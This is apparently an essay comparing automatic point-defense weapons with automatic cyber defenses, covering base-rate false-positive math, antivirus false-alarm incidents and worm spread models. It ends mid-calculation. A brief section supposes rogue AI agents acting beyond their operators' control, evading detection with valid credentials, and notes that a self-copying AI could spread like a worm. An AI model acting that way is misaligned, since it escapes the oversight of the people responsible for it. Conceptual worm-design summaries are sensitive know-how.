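# Automatic DDoS mitigation, malware quarantine and email filtering as cyber counterparts of point defense

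## What point defense is and which cyber defenses resemble it

Automatic cyber defenses are programs that act against hostile traffic, files or messages without a person approving each action. Most internet users depend on them daily and rarely notice. For example, a mail provider moves a message to the junk folder, an antivirus program quarantines a download, or a hosting company blocks a flood of junk traffic. People decide beforehand what the program may do and under which conditions, and in large installations it then acts many thousands of times a day.

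Armed forces have a similar arrangement in point defense, the use of weapons that shoot down incoming missiles, rockets or drones close to what they protect, often automatically. The comparison is useful because officers, lawyers and officials have had to spell out when a weapon may fire without a new order. Under per-incident approval, a person approves each defensive action before the system takes it, while under pre-delegated response the system acts on rules people set in advance, without further approval.

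### Phalanx and the seconds before impact

The Phalanx Close-In Weapon System, a radar-guided 20-millimeter Gatling gun, is a simple example of pre-delegated response. The US Navy first installed it in 1980, on the carrier USS Coral Sea, as an inner layer of defense against missiles and aircraft that have got past all other defenses. According to the U.S. Navy fact file *MK 15* (2021), Phalanx searches for targets, evaluates and tracks them, fires, and checks whether it has destroyed them, all by itself. It fires 4,500 rounds a minute at missiles from a magazine of 1,550, enough for about 20 seconds. Kunstmann's *Close-in Weapons Systems* (2025), an article for the Navy's weapons center at Dahlgren, explains that the gun is automated because the threat is seconds from impact and the response has to be faster than a human can react.

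An attack on January 30, 2024 showed how few seconds point defense can have to stop a missile. Houthi militants in Yemen fired an anti-ship cruise missile toward the Red Sea, and the destroyer USS Gravely shot it down, according to an announcement that night by CENTCOM (2024), the US military command for the region. Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024) reports that a defense official later confirmed the ship had used Phalanx but declined to explain why none of its longer-range weapons had dealt with the missile. In Lendon's *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*, written for CNN, former Navy captain Carl Schuster estimated that the missile was traveling at about 600 miles an hour and was some 4 seconds from the hull when a burst of 2 to 3 seconds destroyed it.

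A missile flying at 600 miles per hour covers a mile in 6 seconds. The defensive missiles that US warships had probably used against earlier Houthi attacks engage at 8 miles or more, which leaves at least 48 seconds. That is enough time for a crew to look at a screen, speak and press a button, but they can do very little in the 6 seconds that a missile one mile away leaves them.

Phalanx protects a correspondingly small area, hardly more than the ship itself. Even a successful shot may not prevent damage, since large fragments can fly up to 500 meters, and Schuster estimated that up to 70% of the debris from a supersonic missile would probably still hit the ship.

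The crew keeps a limited role. In manual mode, Phalanx identifies a threat and recommends firing, and a sailor fires. In automatic mode, the gun fires on its own while a sailor watches and can stop it. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, give the usual terms for these arrangements. A person is "in the loop" when the machine waits for human input, "on the loop" when it runs by itself and the person can intervene, and "out of the loop" when the person cannot. They counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that have a human-supervised automatic mode, all for defending bases and vehicles against attacks that come with little warning.

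Human supervision may be of limited value when an engagement lasts only a few seconds. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that supervision tends to decay into rubber-stamping under real operating conditions. The group wants Congress to require at least 5 seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal engagement, with an exemption for time-critical defensive systems. The Gravely incident shows why they need one, since a 5-second wait would have used up nearly all the time the missile needed to cover its last mile. People therefore control point defense mostly through earlier decisions, above all when and where to switch on the automatic mode.

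That decision can go wrong in both directions. According to the hobbyist site Military Machine, the crew of the frigate USS Stark had not activated its working Phalanx when two Exocet missiles hit the ship in 1987 and killed 37 sailors, and the Navy afterwards required the automatic mode in combat zones. A Phalanx also once opened fire on a friendly American jet, according to National Security Journal, another popular outlet. Larger air defense systems have a worse record. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of what operators do in such systems, examines the Patriot missile system's friendly-fire killings and the shooting down of the airliner Iran Air 655 on July 3, 1988.

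### The local-defense rule in Directive 3000.09

US policy treats point defense as a special case. The Department of Defense's governing directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Phalanx in automatic mode fits that definition. Such a weapon normally needs approval from two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development, and a second approval at the same level before fielding.

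Paragraph 1.2.d.(2) waives this senior review for "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons that engage materiel targets (equipment, not people) in local defense to intercept "attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". The weapon must be defending an installation with personnel or a platform with people on board. Per-incident approval breaks down in both kinds of attack, because a time-critical attack leaves too little time for each decision and a saturation attack brings too many targets at once. "Operator-supervised" means that operators must be able to step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, including when the weapon has failed.

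The exemption waives little beyond the senior review. Testing, verification and legal review still apply, officials must document that the intended use falls within the exemption, and commanders need specific approval to use the weapon outside it. The Department of Defense's 2012 version covered static defense of manned installations and onboard defense of manned platforms. The 2023 version adds networked defense, in which the weapon need not be at the place it protects.

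The same directive does not cover automatic defense of computer networks, because it excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". The 2012 version contained a similar exclusion, which Nextgov's *Pentagon exempts cyber weapons from collateral damage directive* (2012) linked to the Pentagon's interest in agile responses to computer threats. The directive therefore neither authorizes nor limits automatic cyber defense, and it would not bind a private mail provider in any case. Point defense and cyber defense are similar in structure, since both act automatically under rules set in advance and under human supervision.

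The text is also under revision. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defense secretary with concerns about the risks of a rapid update. He asked what would offset those risks if a revision shortened testing or limited operators' judgment over the use of force.

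### The cyber counterparts

DDoS mitigation protects a network against a volumetric distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many machines send a flood of traffic to exhaust the target's network or servers. Scrubbing removes the attack traffic and passes on only legitimate traffic, while blackholing discards everything sent to the address under attack to save the rest of the network. Antivirus quarantine moves a suspect file to a place where it can do no harm but can still be restored. A file is suspect if it matches a signature, a pattern that identifies known malware, or looks malicious on other grounds. Email filtering examines each incoming message and delivers it, diverts it to a junk folder or refuses it.

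Like Phalanx, all of these defenses sit close to a bounded thing (a block of network addresses, a computer, a mailbox) and act on whatever arrives there. People make their decisions beforehand, when analysts write signatures and rules and administrators set thresholds, such as the score above which a message counts as spam or the traffic volume at which scrubbing begins. Afterwards, users and support staff undo errors by restoring a file or moving an invoice out of the junk folder. Nobody can undo a gun's hit on the wrong aircraft, and this is probably the largest single difference between the military case and the cyber ones.

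These defenses can follow different kinds of rules. ARI points out that older air defense systems such as Aegis and Patriot run on fixed if-then code, so engineers can trace why a given input led to a given output. Signature detection is similar, because someone has decided in advance what counts as hostile. It catches known attacks quickly but misses new ones. Anomaly detection instead flags whatever is unusual for a particular user or computer. It can catch new attacks, but it also flags harmless unusual activity, and a patient attacker can gradually get it to treat his presence as normal.

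The cyber defenses also handle far more cases than Phalanx does. A ship's crew may go years without firing the gun at a real missile, but a large provider's mail filter processes messages constantly, so even a very rare kind of mistake happens every day.

### False positives and the base rate

A false positive is a harmless item that the defense treats as an attack. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the defense wrongly acts on. Precision is the share of the defense's actions that hit a real attack, and the base rate is the share of examined items that are hostile. A low false-positive rate does not guarantee high precision, so a filter that wrongly blocks only one harmless file in a thousand can still be wrong in many of its blocks.

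Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, connects these quantities. Write *b* for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate (the share of hostile items that the defense catches) and *f* for the false-positive rate. Then

precision = (*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

The numerator is the share of all items that are hostile and caught. The denominator adds the share that are harmless and caught by mistake. When *b* is tiny, 1 − *b* is almost 1, so even a small *f* can make the harmless items caught far outnumber the hostile ones.

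Suppose an antivirus service examines 10 million files a day, 1 in 10,000 of them is malicious, and the service detects 99% of the malicious ones. It would then quarantine 990 of the 1,000 malicious files. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would also quarantine about 10,000 harmless files, so its precision, the share of quarantined files that are malicious, would be only 9%. With a false-positive rate of 0.001%, it would quarantine about 100 harmless files, and its precision would be 91%.

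| Base rate | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Right actions | Wrong actions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 0.1% | 990 | about 10,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 0.001% | 990 | about 100 | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 70% | 0.001% | 700 | about 100 | 88% |
| 1 in 10 | 99% | 0.1% | 990,000 | 9,000 | 99% |

The lower rows vary the other quantities. A much weaker detector, which misses 30% of the malicious files, loses only about three percentage points of precision. When malicious items are a thousand times more common, the sloppy filter in the top row has excellent precision, but it still blocks 9,000 harmless files or messages a day.

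*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this reasoning to systems that search computer logs for signs of a break-in. It begins with a medical test that is 99% accurate, for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because healthy people so greatly outnumber sick ones. People who judge such cases by intuition tend to ignore the base rate, here 1 in 10,000, which gives the fallacy its name.

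He then imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations, which produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. The base rate is therefore 2 in 100,000. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, precision is 66% if the system detects every intrusion and 58% if it detects 70% of them. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, precision drops to around 2%, and Axelsson remarks that by then nobody will care when the alarm goes off. His figures for the site are plausible guesses. He had no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants, which suggested that most people lose faith in a device well before half its alarms are false.

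Axelsson was writing about alarms that a person reads, and automatic action changes the problem. At the higher false-positive rate in the antivirus example, approving each response individually would require about 11,000 decisions a day. At one minute each, that is more than 180 hours of work, and ten out of eleven alarms would be false. Pre-delegated response removes this work, along with the risk that a tired analyst approves everything without checking. But each false alarm then results in a blocked file or a lost message, so the false-positive rate has to be low enough for the people affected to tolerate.

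*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, a paper in operations research, analyzes rules for how long to wait before responding to signals, because acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring them makes the detector useless. More recently, Erbacher et al. (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, returned to Axelsson's argument and urged researchers to study false positives as closely as correct detections.

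The same base-rate problem is easier for point defense. Few harmless objects fly straight at a warship at 600 miles an hour, and a crew can leave the automatic mode off in peaceful waters, where almost everything in the sky is innocent. Switching it on is in effect a judgment about the base rate of attacks. A mail server or an antivirus program has no comparable safe period, because hostile and harmless items reach it mixed together all day.

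### Rogue AI as a new kind of incoming threat

Since 2025, defenders have also faced intrusions run by AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. A person usually sets the agent's task, whereas a rogue AI would pursue aims its developers or operators did not authorize and act beyond their control. Because agents can work at machine speed and in many copies, their attacks seem at first to be both time-critical and saturating, the two conditions in the Pentagon's local-defense rule.

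People judged automatic blocking by the speed and number of attacks, but also by how reliably a defense could tell an attack from ordinary activity and how much harm its mistakes would do. Unlike a missile, an intruder with a stolen password can pass for normal traffic, and Axelsson's list of what detection systems must catch already included attackers who use the identity of a legitimate user. An AI agent that a company has itself installed, and that holds valid credentials, may be harder still to distinguish from ordinary activity. The comparison with rogue AI therefore depends on which properties of floods, malware and unwanted mail made automatic action against them acceptable, and how far a rogue AI's conduct shares those properties.

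## Antivirus quarantine and its false alarms, from the 1990s

Antivirus scanning is the oldest of the three cyber defenses, and it acts on files that the user already has and may need. If a scanner wrongly quarantines a rarely used program, one person temporarily loses a tool, but if it quarantines part of Windows, every computer that received the same antivirus update can fail within hours. Vendors made that kind of mistake several times between 2007 and 2023, and most customers still let their scanners quarantine files without approval.

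### How a scanner decides

A scanner usually checks a file in stages, starting with signature matching, which takes the least computation. A signature can be as simple as a particular sequence of bytes. Analysts or automated systems at the vendor write the signatures, and customers' computers download them in definition files, typically at least once a day. A good signature occurs in every copy of the malware and in no harmless file. The second condition is harder to check because nobody has a complete collection of harmless files.

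Users can scan the whole disk on demand, but most scanning is on-access. A driver in the operating system intercepts each attempt to open a file, holds the request while the scanner checks the file, and refuses the request if the file seems malicious. These checks are too frequent and must finish too quickly for a person to approve each decision.

If no signature matches, heuristics look for features that malware tends to have, such as hidden code or instructions that alter other programs. Some products also run the file briefly in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage, or apply a machine-learning model trained on good and bad files. These methods can catch malware that nobody has seen before, but they rely on weaker evidence. *Details of False Alarms* (2026), by the Austrian test laboratory AV-Comparatives, lists the harmless files that products flagged in March 2026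 and the name each product gave to the malware it reported. Of Malwarebytes' 23 false alarms, 15 have names that point to heuristics, machine learning or a sandbox.

The scanner can also send the vendor's servers a fingerprint of the file, a short code computed from its contents, and the servers look up data on that file from other customers. A file that has been on millions of computers for years is probably safe, while one that first appeared an hour ago on three computers is more suspicious. The lookup also prevents false alarms because the servers hold whitelists of files known to be harmless. Without a connection, the scanner may miss more malware and raise more false alarms.

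Finally, the scanner can watch a program after it has started, stop it when it makes changes typical of malware, and reverse those changes. For its *Malware Protection Test March 2026* (2026), AV-Comparatives scanned 10,000 recent malware samples with each of 20 products on Windows 11, then ran the samples that each product had missed. McAfee recognized 86.1% of the samples offline and 99.2% online, and its protection rose to 99.97% once the remaining samples ran. Bitdefender recognized 97.6% both offline and online, so it depended much less on its servers.

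When a scanner flags a file as malicious, it can block access to the file, try to remove the malicious part, quarantine the file or delete it. A quarantined file is kept in a protected folder, in a form that cannot run, with a record of where it came from. The difference between quarantine and deletion matters most when the scanner flags a harmless file. After a McAfee false alarm in 2006, eWeek reported that the company had released a tool to restore quarantined files but was still looking into whether it could make an undelete tool for customers who had set their scanners to delete.

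### From asking the user to acting by default

In the early 1990s, a typical virus scanner for MS-DOS, then the operating system of most personal computers, ran when the user started it. It listed the infected files and left the user to clean or delete them. This per-incident approval was workable while viruses traveled mainly on floppy disks and a new one might take months to spread.

Researchers at IBM, among them Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White, expected the internet to cut the time a virus took to spread from months to days or hours. During the 1990s they developed what IBM called a digital immune system. When a customer's scanner found something suspicious that matched no signature, it sent a copy to a central laboratory. Programs there let the virus infect decoy files on an isolated machine, extracted a signature from the infected copies, tested a cure and sent it first to the computer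 that had reported the virus and then to others. To avoid false alarms, the software used a large collection of legitimate code to estimate how likely each candidate signature was to appear by chance in ordinary programs. Symantec, the maker of Norton AntiVirus, agreed with IBM in 1998 to bring the system to market.

Under this design, the user no longer decided what to do with the file, and in routine cases an analyst no longer wrote the signature. Users can rarely judge an unfamiliar file better than the scanner, so their approval had never been much of a safeguard. Losing the analyst's check was more serious, because an analyst may notice that a signature also matches part of Windows.

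Testing laboratories now score antivirus products in a way that discourages them from prompting the user. AV-Comparatives gives half credit for a sample if protection depends on the user's answer to a prompt. In March 2026, none of the 20 products it tested received half credit for any sample. The German laboratory AV-TEST describes its methods in *Test Modules under Windows*, which treats prompts during the installation of legitimate software as a disturbance, alongside false warnings.

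### Symantec in China, May 2007

On May 17, 2007 (May 18 in China), Symantec released an update that made its Norton products mistake two Windows files, netapi32.dll and lsasrv.dll, for a backdoor called Haxdoor. According to Virus Bulletin's *Norton FP trashes Chinese systems* (2007), the error affected certain Simplified Chinese versions of Windows XP Service Pack 2. Affected computers kept working until their owners shut them down or restarted them, then showed only a blue screen.

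MCPmag's *The Day Symantec Couldn't Speak Chinese* (2007) traces the error to Symantec's automated threat analysis system, which generated signatures without an analyst. The error occurred only on Chinese-language Windows with a particular Microsoft security patch installed, so tests on English-language Windows or on a Chinese copy without the patch would not have revealed it.

Symantec published a corrected update after about 13 hours, but computers that no longer started could not download it. Owners had to replace the missing files through the Windows Recovery Console, a repair mode that runs without the rest of Windows. Some press coverage suggested that many Chinese users could not do this because they had pirated copies and no installation disk. MCPmag columnist Russ Cooper disagreed, arguing that a pirated copy could not have installed the patch and so would never have been affected.

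Estimates of the damage differ widely. The Chinese security firm Rising said that 7,000 affected users had contacted its support lines. That figure is a minimum, since it counts only people who contacted a company that did not make the faulty product. Virus Bulletin put the total in the tens of thousands, and Neowin's *Norton Antivirus targets Windows files on Chinese computers* cites the state news agency Xinhua for a figure in the millions. Virus Bulletin's *Symantec sued for false positive* (2007) reported that a lawyer in Guangdong sued Symantec for about $213.

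### McAfee's update 5958, April 2010

McAfee released definition file 5958 at 6 a.m. Pacific time on April 21, 2010. It contained a signature for W32/Wecorl.a, a virus that attacks Windows system files and memory. On computers running Windows XP Service Pack 3, the signature also matched svchost.exe, a harmless program that Windows uses to run many of its background services, including networking. Malware often injects itself into svchost, Johannes Ullrich of the SANS Internet Storm Center told Krebs on Security (2010), so scanners have good reason to examine it closely.

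Newton (2010), in *McAfee false positive detection of w32/wecorl.a when using 5958 DAT file*, passed on to administrators a Microsoft alert about a file that McAfee's scanner had mistaken for w32/wecorl.a. According to the alert, once the scanner had quarantined the file, a computer might shut itself down, crash to a blue screen, or keep running without a network connection.

The lost connection made this failure much harder to repair than an ordinary false alarm. Large organizations ran McAfee's scanners from a central server with a program called ePolicy Orchestrator. Bruneau (2010), in *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues*, written for the Storm Center, reported that this program seemed to have spread the bad file faster inside companies. Administrators then could not use it to send the correction, because the affected computers were no longer on the network. Someone had to start each machine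 in Windows' safe mode, copy a correction file into McAfee's folder, restore svchost.exe if it was missing, and restart. One reader of Bruneau's account expected to have to visit 1,000 computers in person with a USB stick.

A few administrators found ways around this. Where svchost.exe was still in place and the computer was only restarting repeatedly, one of them had each machine copy the correction from a server during startup. Bruneau thought Intel's vPro, a remote repair technology, might help on the business computers that had it.

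McAfee said that its faulty update had affected less than half of one percent of its business accounts. IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe* mentions guesses of up to 300,000 computers, or half of one percent of the 60 million business users McAfee claimed to protect. Individual reports make a figure of that size plausible. Dark Reading's *Crippling McAfee Virus Update Could Have Long-Term Fallout* (2010) quotes the security expert Lucas Lundgren as saying that Sweden's largest local telephone company had lost the use of 17,000 machines and Swedish municipalities another 10,000. Infosecurity Magazine's *McAfee blames QA process change for faulty update* cites reports that 50,000 computers at one American multinational were restarting. Police forces, hospitals and universities also lost the use of machines.

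IEEE Spectrum also cites an estimate that each computer needed about 30 minutes of manual work. For the Swedish telephone company alone, that comes to 8,500 hours. McAfee offered to reimburse reasonable repair costs, though apparently not customers' lost business. The security firm ESET found that people searching Google for help were getting malicious results that promoted fake antivirus programs.

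The cause was a gap in testing. McAfee told corporate customers that it had not tested XP Service Pack 3 together with version 8.7 of its business scanner, a common combination. 404 Tech Support's *Follow-up* (2010), a customer's notes of a meeting with a McAfee engineer, reports that an experienced engineer had changed the test environment to match that of a government defense customer, and nobody had changed it back. This account is second-hand, but it fits McAfee's public statement that a recent change to its test environment had let the faulty file through.

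### Webroot in 2017 and Microsoft Defender in 2023

By 2017 some vendors distributed verdicts from their own servers within minutes, so mistakes spread just as quickly. On April 24, 2017, the American vendor Webroot published a faulty rule that classed harmless applications as malware. The rule was live for 13 minutes, according to Webroot (2017), and in that time scanners quarantined programs on customers' computers. Metzger (2017), in *Webroot false positive blocks Windows files*, describes users complaining of failed servers and business applications. Many of the customers were managed service providers, which look after the computers of many smaller businesses.

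Webroot reversed the verdict on its servers, but the files on customers' computers stayed in quarantine. It first offered a manual fix, and two days after the error it issued a utility that released and restored the files. Meanwhile it warned customers not to uninstall the product or empty the quarantine, since either would make the files unrecoverable. Webroot could distribute its repair over the network, whereas McAfee's customers had to go from desk to desk. The work still took days, and Webroot had about 80 support tickets open on April 28.

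On January 13, 2023, a faulty update caused Microsoft Defender, the security software built into Windows, to delete ordinary program shortcuts from desktops, taskbars and Start menus. Defender offers organizations a set of rules that block actions attackers commonly use. One of these rules stops macros, small programs inside Office documents, from calling certain Windows functions, but after the update it also treated the shortcuts as hostile.

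The programs remained on the disk, but many employees could no longer find them. Microsoft corrected the update and advised administrators to switch the rule to audit mode, which records what the rule would have blocked without blocking it. It also published a script that recreated shortcuts for common programs. The files Defender had deleted were trivial, but replacing them took more effort than releasing them from quarantine would have.

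### What vendors changed

After 2010 McAfee planned to whitelist critical system files through Artemis, its cloud service. With such a whitelist, the scanner leaves a genuine copy of svchost.exe alone even if a malware signature matches it. Malware can use the same file name, so the scanner has to verify the copy, usually by its fingerprint or the publisher's digital signature. The list also has to keep up with every language version and patch of Windows, as Symantec's failure in China had shown.

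McAfee also promised to test each definition file in its main laboratory, in a second laboratory and on its own IT department's computers before release. Business customers could submit a copy of their standard installation so that McAfee could test updates against software that existed only in their company. Automated controls were meant to prevent anyone from leaving the test environment in an altered state again. IEEE Spectrum's writer was skeptical and recalled similar promises after a false alarm in 2008.

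The company also found that it could not withdraw a bad file quickly, because many servers held copies of it. It planned better ways to withdraw files, warn customers and return to an earlier version. Another idea was to stop sending definition files to single-function computers, which malware is unlikely to reach. A warship's crew makes a similar choice when it keeps Phalanx out of automatic mode in peaceful waters.

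The simplest protection for a customer is to delay updates, but computers stay exposed to the latest viruses for as long as administrators wait, as Jason Miller of the security company Shavlik points out in Prince (2010), *McAfee AV Update Issue Should Make Businesses Consider Controlled Approach*. John Pescatore, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, did not think that one incident obliged companies to go back to fully testing every update, but he recommended waiting a few hours, or at least trying the update on one standard computer and restarting it.

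Many organizations already installed each definition file on a small group of machines first. A McAfee user proposed automating this, with a wait of perhaps four hours before the file went to everyone else. But someone has to install each file first, and the 404 Tech Support notes raised the question of what would happen if everybody delayed.

Vendors can solve that problem by releasing updates in stages. They send an update to a small share of customers, watch for crashes or a sudden jump in detections, and then continue or withdraw it. Adoption was still uneven many years later. CrowdStrike, for example, promised staged release for its rapid content updates only after one crashed millions of Windows computers in July 2024.

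Restore tools also improved. The day after its failure, McAfee released one that suppressed the faulty detection and put svchost.exe back, and Microsoft explained how to restore the file from quarantine. These tools work only if the scanner kept the file and the computer can start, and preferably reach the network. A vendor can therefore tolerate more mistakes on a video player than on svchost.exe, even if its scanner assigns both detections the same confidence.

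### What independent tests find

In AV-Comparatives' test of March 2026, all products had protection rates above 99%, but the number of false alarms per product ranged from 2 to 54.

| Product | Malware samples missed, of 10,000 | Protection rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky | 3 | 99.97% | 2 |
| Microsoft | 7 | 99.93% | 3 |
| Bitdefender | 6 | 99.94% | 4 |
| Trend Micro | 91 | 99.09% | 8 |
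| McAfee | 3 | 99.97% | 14 |
| F-Secure | 2 | 99.98% | 19 |
| Panda | 83 | 99.17% | 54 |

A single scanner can catch more malware by accepting more false alarms, which AV-Comparatives notes is an easy way to get a high malware score. Across products, the two are only weakly related. Kaspersky missed one more sample than F-Secure but raised 17 fewer false alarms, while Panda did badly on both. The difference probably comes from how much each vendor knows about harmless files. AV-Comparatives lowers a product's award if it raises more than 10 false alarms, so vendors have a commercial reason to avoid them.

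The products' mistakes are not independent. Several vendors license the same engine. Avast, AVG and Norton share one and had identical lists of nine false alarms. One harmless package, listed as Thinkgrinder, set off 15 of the 20 products. AV-Comparatives complains that some vendors defend a false alarm by saying that other vendors flag the same file, which it calls copycat behavior. An administrator who checks a suspicious file with several scanners therefore gets fewer independent results than the number of scanners suggests.

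AV-TEST uses much larger collections of harmless files. *Protection packages put to an endurance test* (Selinger, 2025) covers 12 products that the laboratory tested from March to August 2025. The products scanned just under 2.7 million harmless files, visited 1,500 websites, and had to allow about 250 applications to install and start. Ten received full marks for telling harmless files from malicious ones. Microsoft Defender lost a small part of its score for quarantining some harmless files, and K7 lost more. Four products, including Defender, detected all the malware. K7 had the weakest detection result, 98.9% in one part of the test.

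### From a count to a false-positive rate

A count of false alarms becomes a rate only when the number of harmless files is known, and AV-Comparatives' report gives no such number. AV-TEST's *Intego One*, a test of a security suite from a company best known for its Mac software, gives both. The products in that round wrongly detected an average of 2 files in a scan of 1,223,746 harmless ones. The false-positive rate is therefore

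2 / 1,223,746 ≈ 0.0000016

or about 1.6 per million, which is 0.00016%. In the earlier example of 10 million files a day, a scanner with this rate would quarantine about 16 harmless files alongside the 990 malicious ones, so its precision would be 98%.

A scanner that makes no mistakes on 2.7 million test files could still have a true error rate as high as about 1.1 per million. This figure is an upper bound at 95% confidence and comes from the "rule of three", which divides 3 by the number of trials. The calculation assumes that the test files are a random sample of the files people use, which they are not.

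AV-TEST draws its files from an archive of known harmless software collected over many years. It removes gray-area programs, such as remote administration tools, password recovery programs and commercial keyloggers, so that every remaining alarm is clearly a mistake. But people do use such tools. A reader of Krebs on Security wrote that a scanner had given him more than 50 false alarms in 2005, mostly on programs of this kind, and that he had not believed any malware warning since. Axelsson expected the same effect in operators who hear too many false alarms. New software and programs that companies write for themselves are also hard to include in an archive.

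The false alarm rate per file does not translate directly into a rate per computer, because false alarms are concentrated in rare software. If each computer held 300,000 files and false alarms fell on them at random at 1.6 per million, a full scan would produce at least one on about four computers in ten. Few users see false alarms that often, because most of their files are common ones that vendors have long since whitelisted. AV-Comparatives estimates how many people use each wrongly flagged file, and it expects most false alarms to involve files with fewer than a thousand users.

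Rare disasters barely affect the results of such tests. AV-Comparatives counts several alarms on the same application as one, so quarantining svchost.exe could add just one false alarm to a product's total, the same as quarantining an obscure utility. Vendors also correct mistakes on very common files quickly, so a laboratory would have to be testing at the right moment to catch one. Webroot's rule would have appeared only in a test run during the 13 minutes it was live.

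## Internet worms and the first case for responses faster than people, 2001–2004

In 2001, antivirus customers could wait hours or days for a new signature. That was usually soon enough for a virus, which spreads only when somebody opens an infected file or starts a computer from an infected disk. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next over a network without anyone's help, usually through a security flaw in software that many of them run, so it can spread as fast as the computers can send data. Measurements of two worms, Code Red in 2001 and Slammer in 2003, persuaded many researchers that defenses would have to react without waiting for people.

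### How a random-scanning worm grows

The simplest kind of worm picks internet addresses at random and sends an attack, or probe, to each. Most probes fail, because no computer uses the address or the one that does lacks the flaw. The internet of 2001 had 2^32 addresses, about 4.3 billion. If *N* computers have the flaw and each infected one sends *r* probes a second, it finds a vulnerable computer on average

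*K* = *r* × *N* / 2^32

times a second. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, used this rate to describe how the infected share *a* of the vulnerable computers changes over time:

d*a*/d*t* = *K* × *a* × (1 − *a*)

The factor *a* is there because every infected computer sends probes. The factor 1 − *a* is there because a probe that reaches an already infected computer achieves nothing. The solution is the logistic curve that epidemiologists use for diseases,

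*a* = e^(*K*(*t* − *T*)) / (1 + e^(*K*(*t* − *T*)))

where *T* is the time at which half the vulnerable computers are infected. Early on, 1 − *a* is almost 1 and the number of infected computers doubles every ln 2 / *K*, or about 0.69 / *K*. Growth then slows as uninfected targets run out. The model leaves out patches, firewalls and congested networks, and it assumes that all infected computers send probes at the same rate. Within those limits it would describe any program that found new computers this way, even an AI system that copied itself.

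### Code Red, July 2001

Code Red attacked Microsoft's IIS web server through a flaw that the security firm eEye had published on June 18, 2001. Microsoft released a patch eight days later. The first version of the worm, in mid-July, spread slowly because a programming mistake made every copy go through the same "random" addresses, so new copies mostly probed computers that older ones had already tried.

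A version without the mistake appeared on July 19. For *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and claffy tracked it by watching a large block of addresses with almost no computers behind them, where nearly all arriving traffic comes from scanning. The worm infected more than 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours, and over 2,000 a minute at its peak. Each infected computer sent about 11 probes a second.

Staniford and colleagues fitted the logistic curve to probe counts from another site and got *K* = 1.8 per hour, a doubling time of about 23 minutes. When the worm became active again on August 1, *K* was only about 0.7. The worm's code had not changed, so it probably spread more slowly because owners had patched more than half of the vulnerable servers in the meantime.

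People had time to respond to Code Red but did not stop it. Network operators blocked incoming web traffic by hand or set their routers to drop connections containing the worm's text, which protected some networks while the worm kept spreading elsewhere. Patching was even slower. It took sixteen days for most of the affected computers to be free of the flaw, and on July 19 the worm infected many computers while their owners were installing the patch. The outbreak ended that night only because the worm's author had programmed it to stop spreading at midnight UTC, and Moore and Shannon (2001) concluded in *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)* that the internet had been lucky.

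### Designs for faster worms

Code Red wasted most of its probes, and Staniford and colleagues worked out how a more careful worm author could avoid this. A worm spends much of its time infecting the first 10,000 or so computers, so its author could collect a list of likely targets beforehand. Each copy would give half of its remaining list to the next computer it infected. The copies could then divide the address space among themselves so that they seldom probed the same address twice.

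They tested these ideas in a simulation with 300,000 vulnerable computers. A worm sending 100 probes a second, ten times as many as a Code Red-like worm, infected nearly all of them in under an hour. With a starting list of 10,000 addresses and coordinated scanning, it needed about 15 minutes. They called this a Warhol worm, after Andy Warhol's remark about fifteen minutes of fame. They estimated that a "flash worm" that started with a list of almost every vulnerable server could finish in less than 30 seconds.

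They also described a slow worm that would be hard to see because it would never scan for targets. It would wait for an infected computer to contact others through ordinary web browsing or file sharing, then spread through that traffic. In one month, computers at a single university had exchanged files with about 9 million different addresses through the file-sharing program KaZaA, so such a worm could reach many computers without any unusual pattern of connections. An automatic defense that looks for sudden, widespread scanning would miss it.

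### Slammer and the fifteen-minute response

Slammer, also called Sapphire, began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday, January 25, 2003. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database software, for which a patch had been available for about six months. The whole worm fit in one 404-byte packet. Slammer sent packets as fast as the infected computer's network connection allowed, whereas Code Red had to open a connection and wait for an answer before it could attack.

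In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) estimated that each infected computer sent an average of about 4,000 probes a second in the early phase, and that the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds during the first minute. The worm reached its full scanning rate of 55 million probes a second after about three minutes. It infected more than 90% of the vulnerable computers within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 computers in all.

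The doubling time is uncertain by a few seconds. The paper equates it with 7 new infections per minute for each infected computer, which under the logistic model would give a doubling every 6 seconds. The average probe rate and 75,000 vulnerable computers give about 10 seconds. The published figure lies between these two, and the difference has little effect on whether a person could have responded in time.

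Suppose an administrator notices the worm, works out what it is and blocks it, all within 15 minutes, which would be very quick for a Saturday morning. Fifteen minutes is 900 seconds, and

900 / 8.5 ≈ 106 doublings

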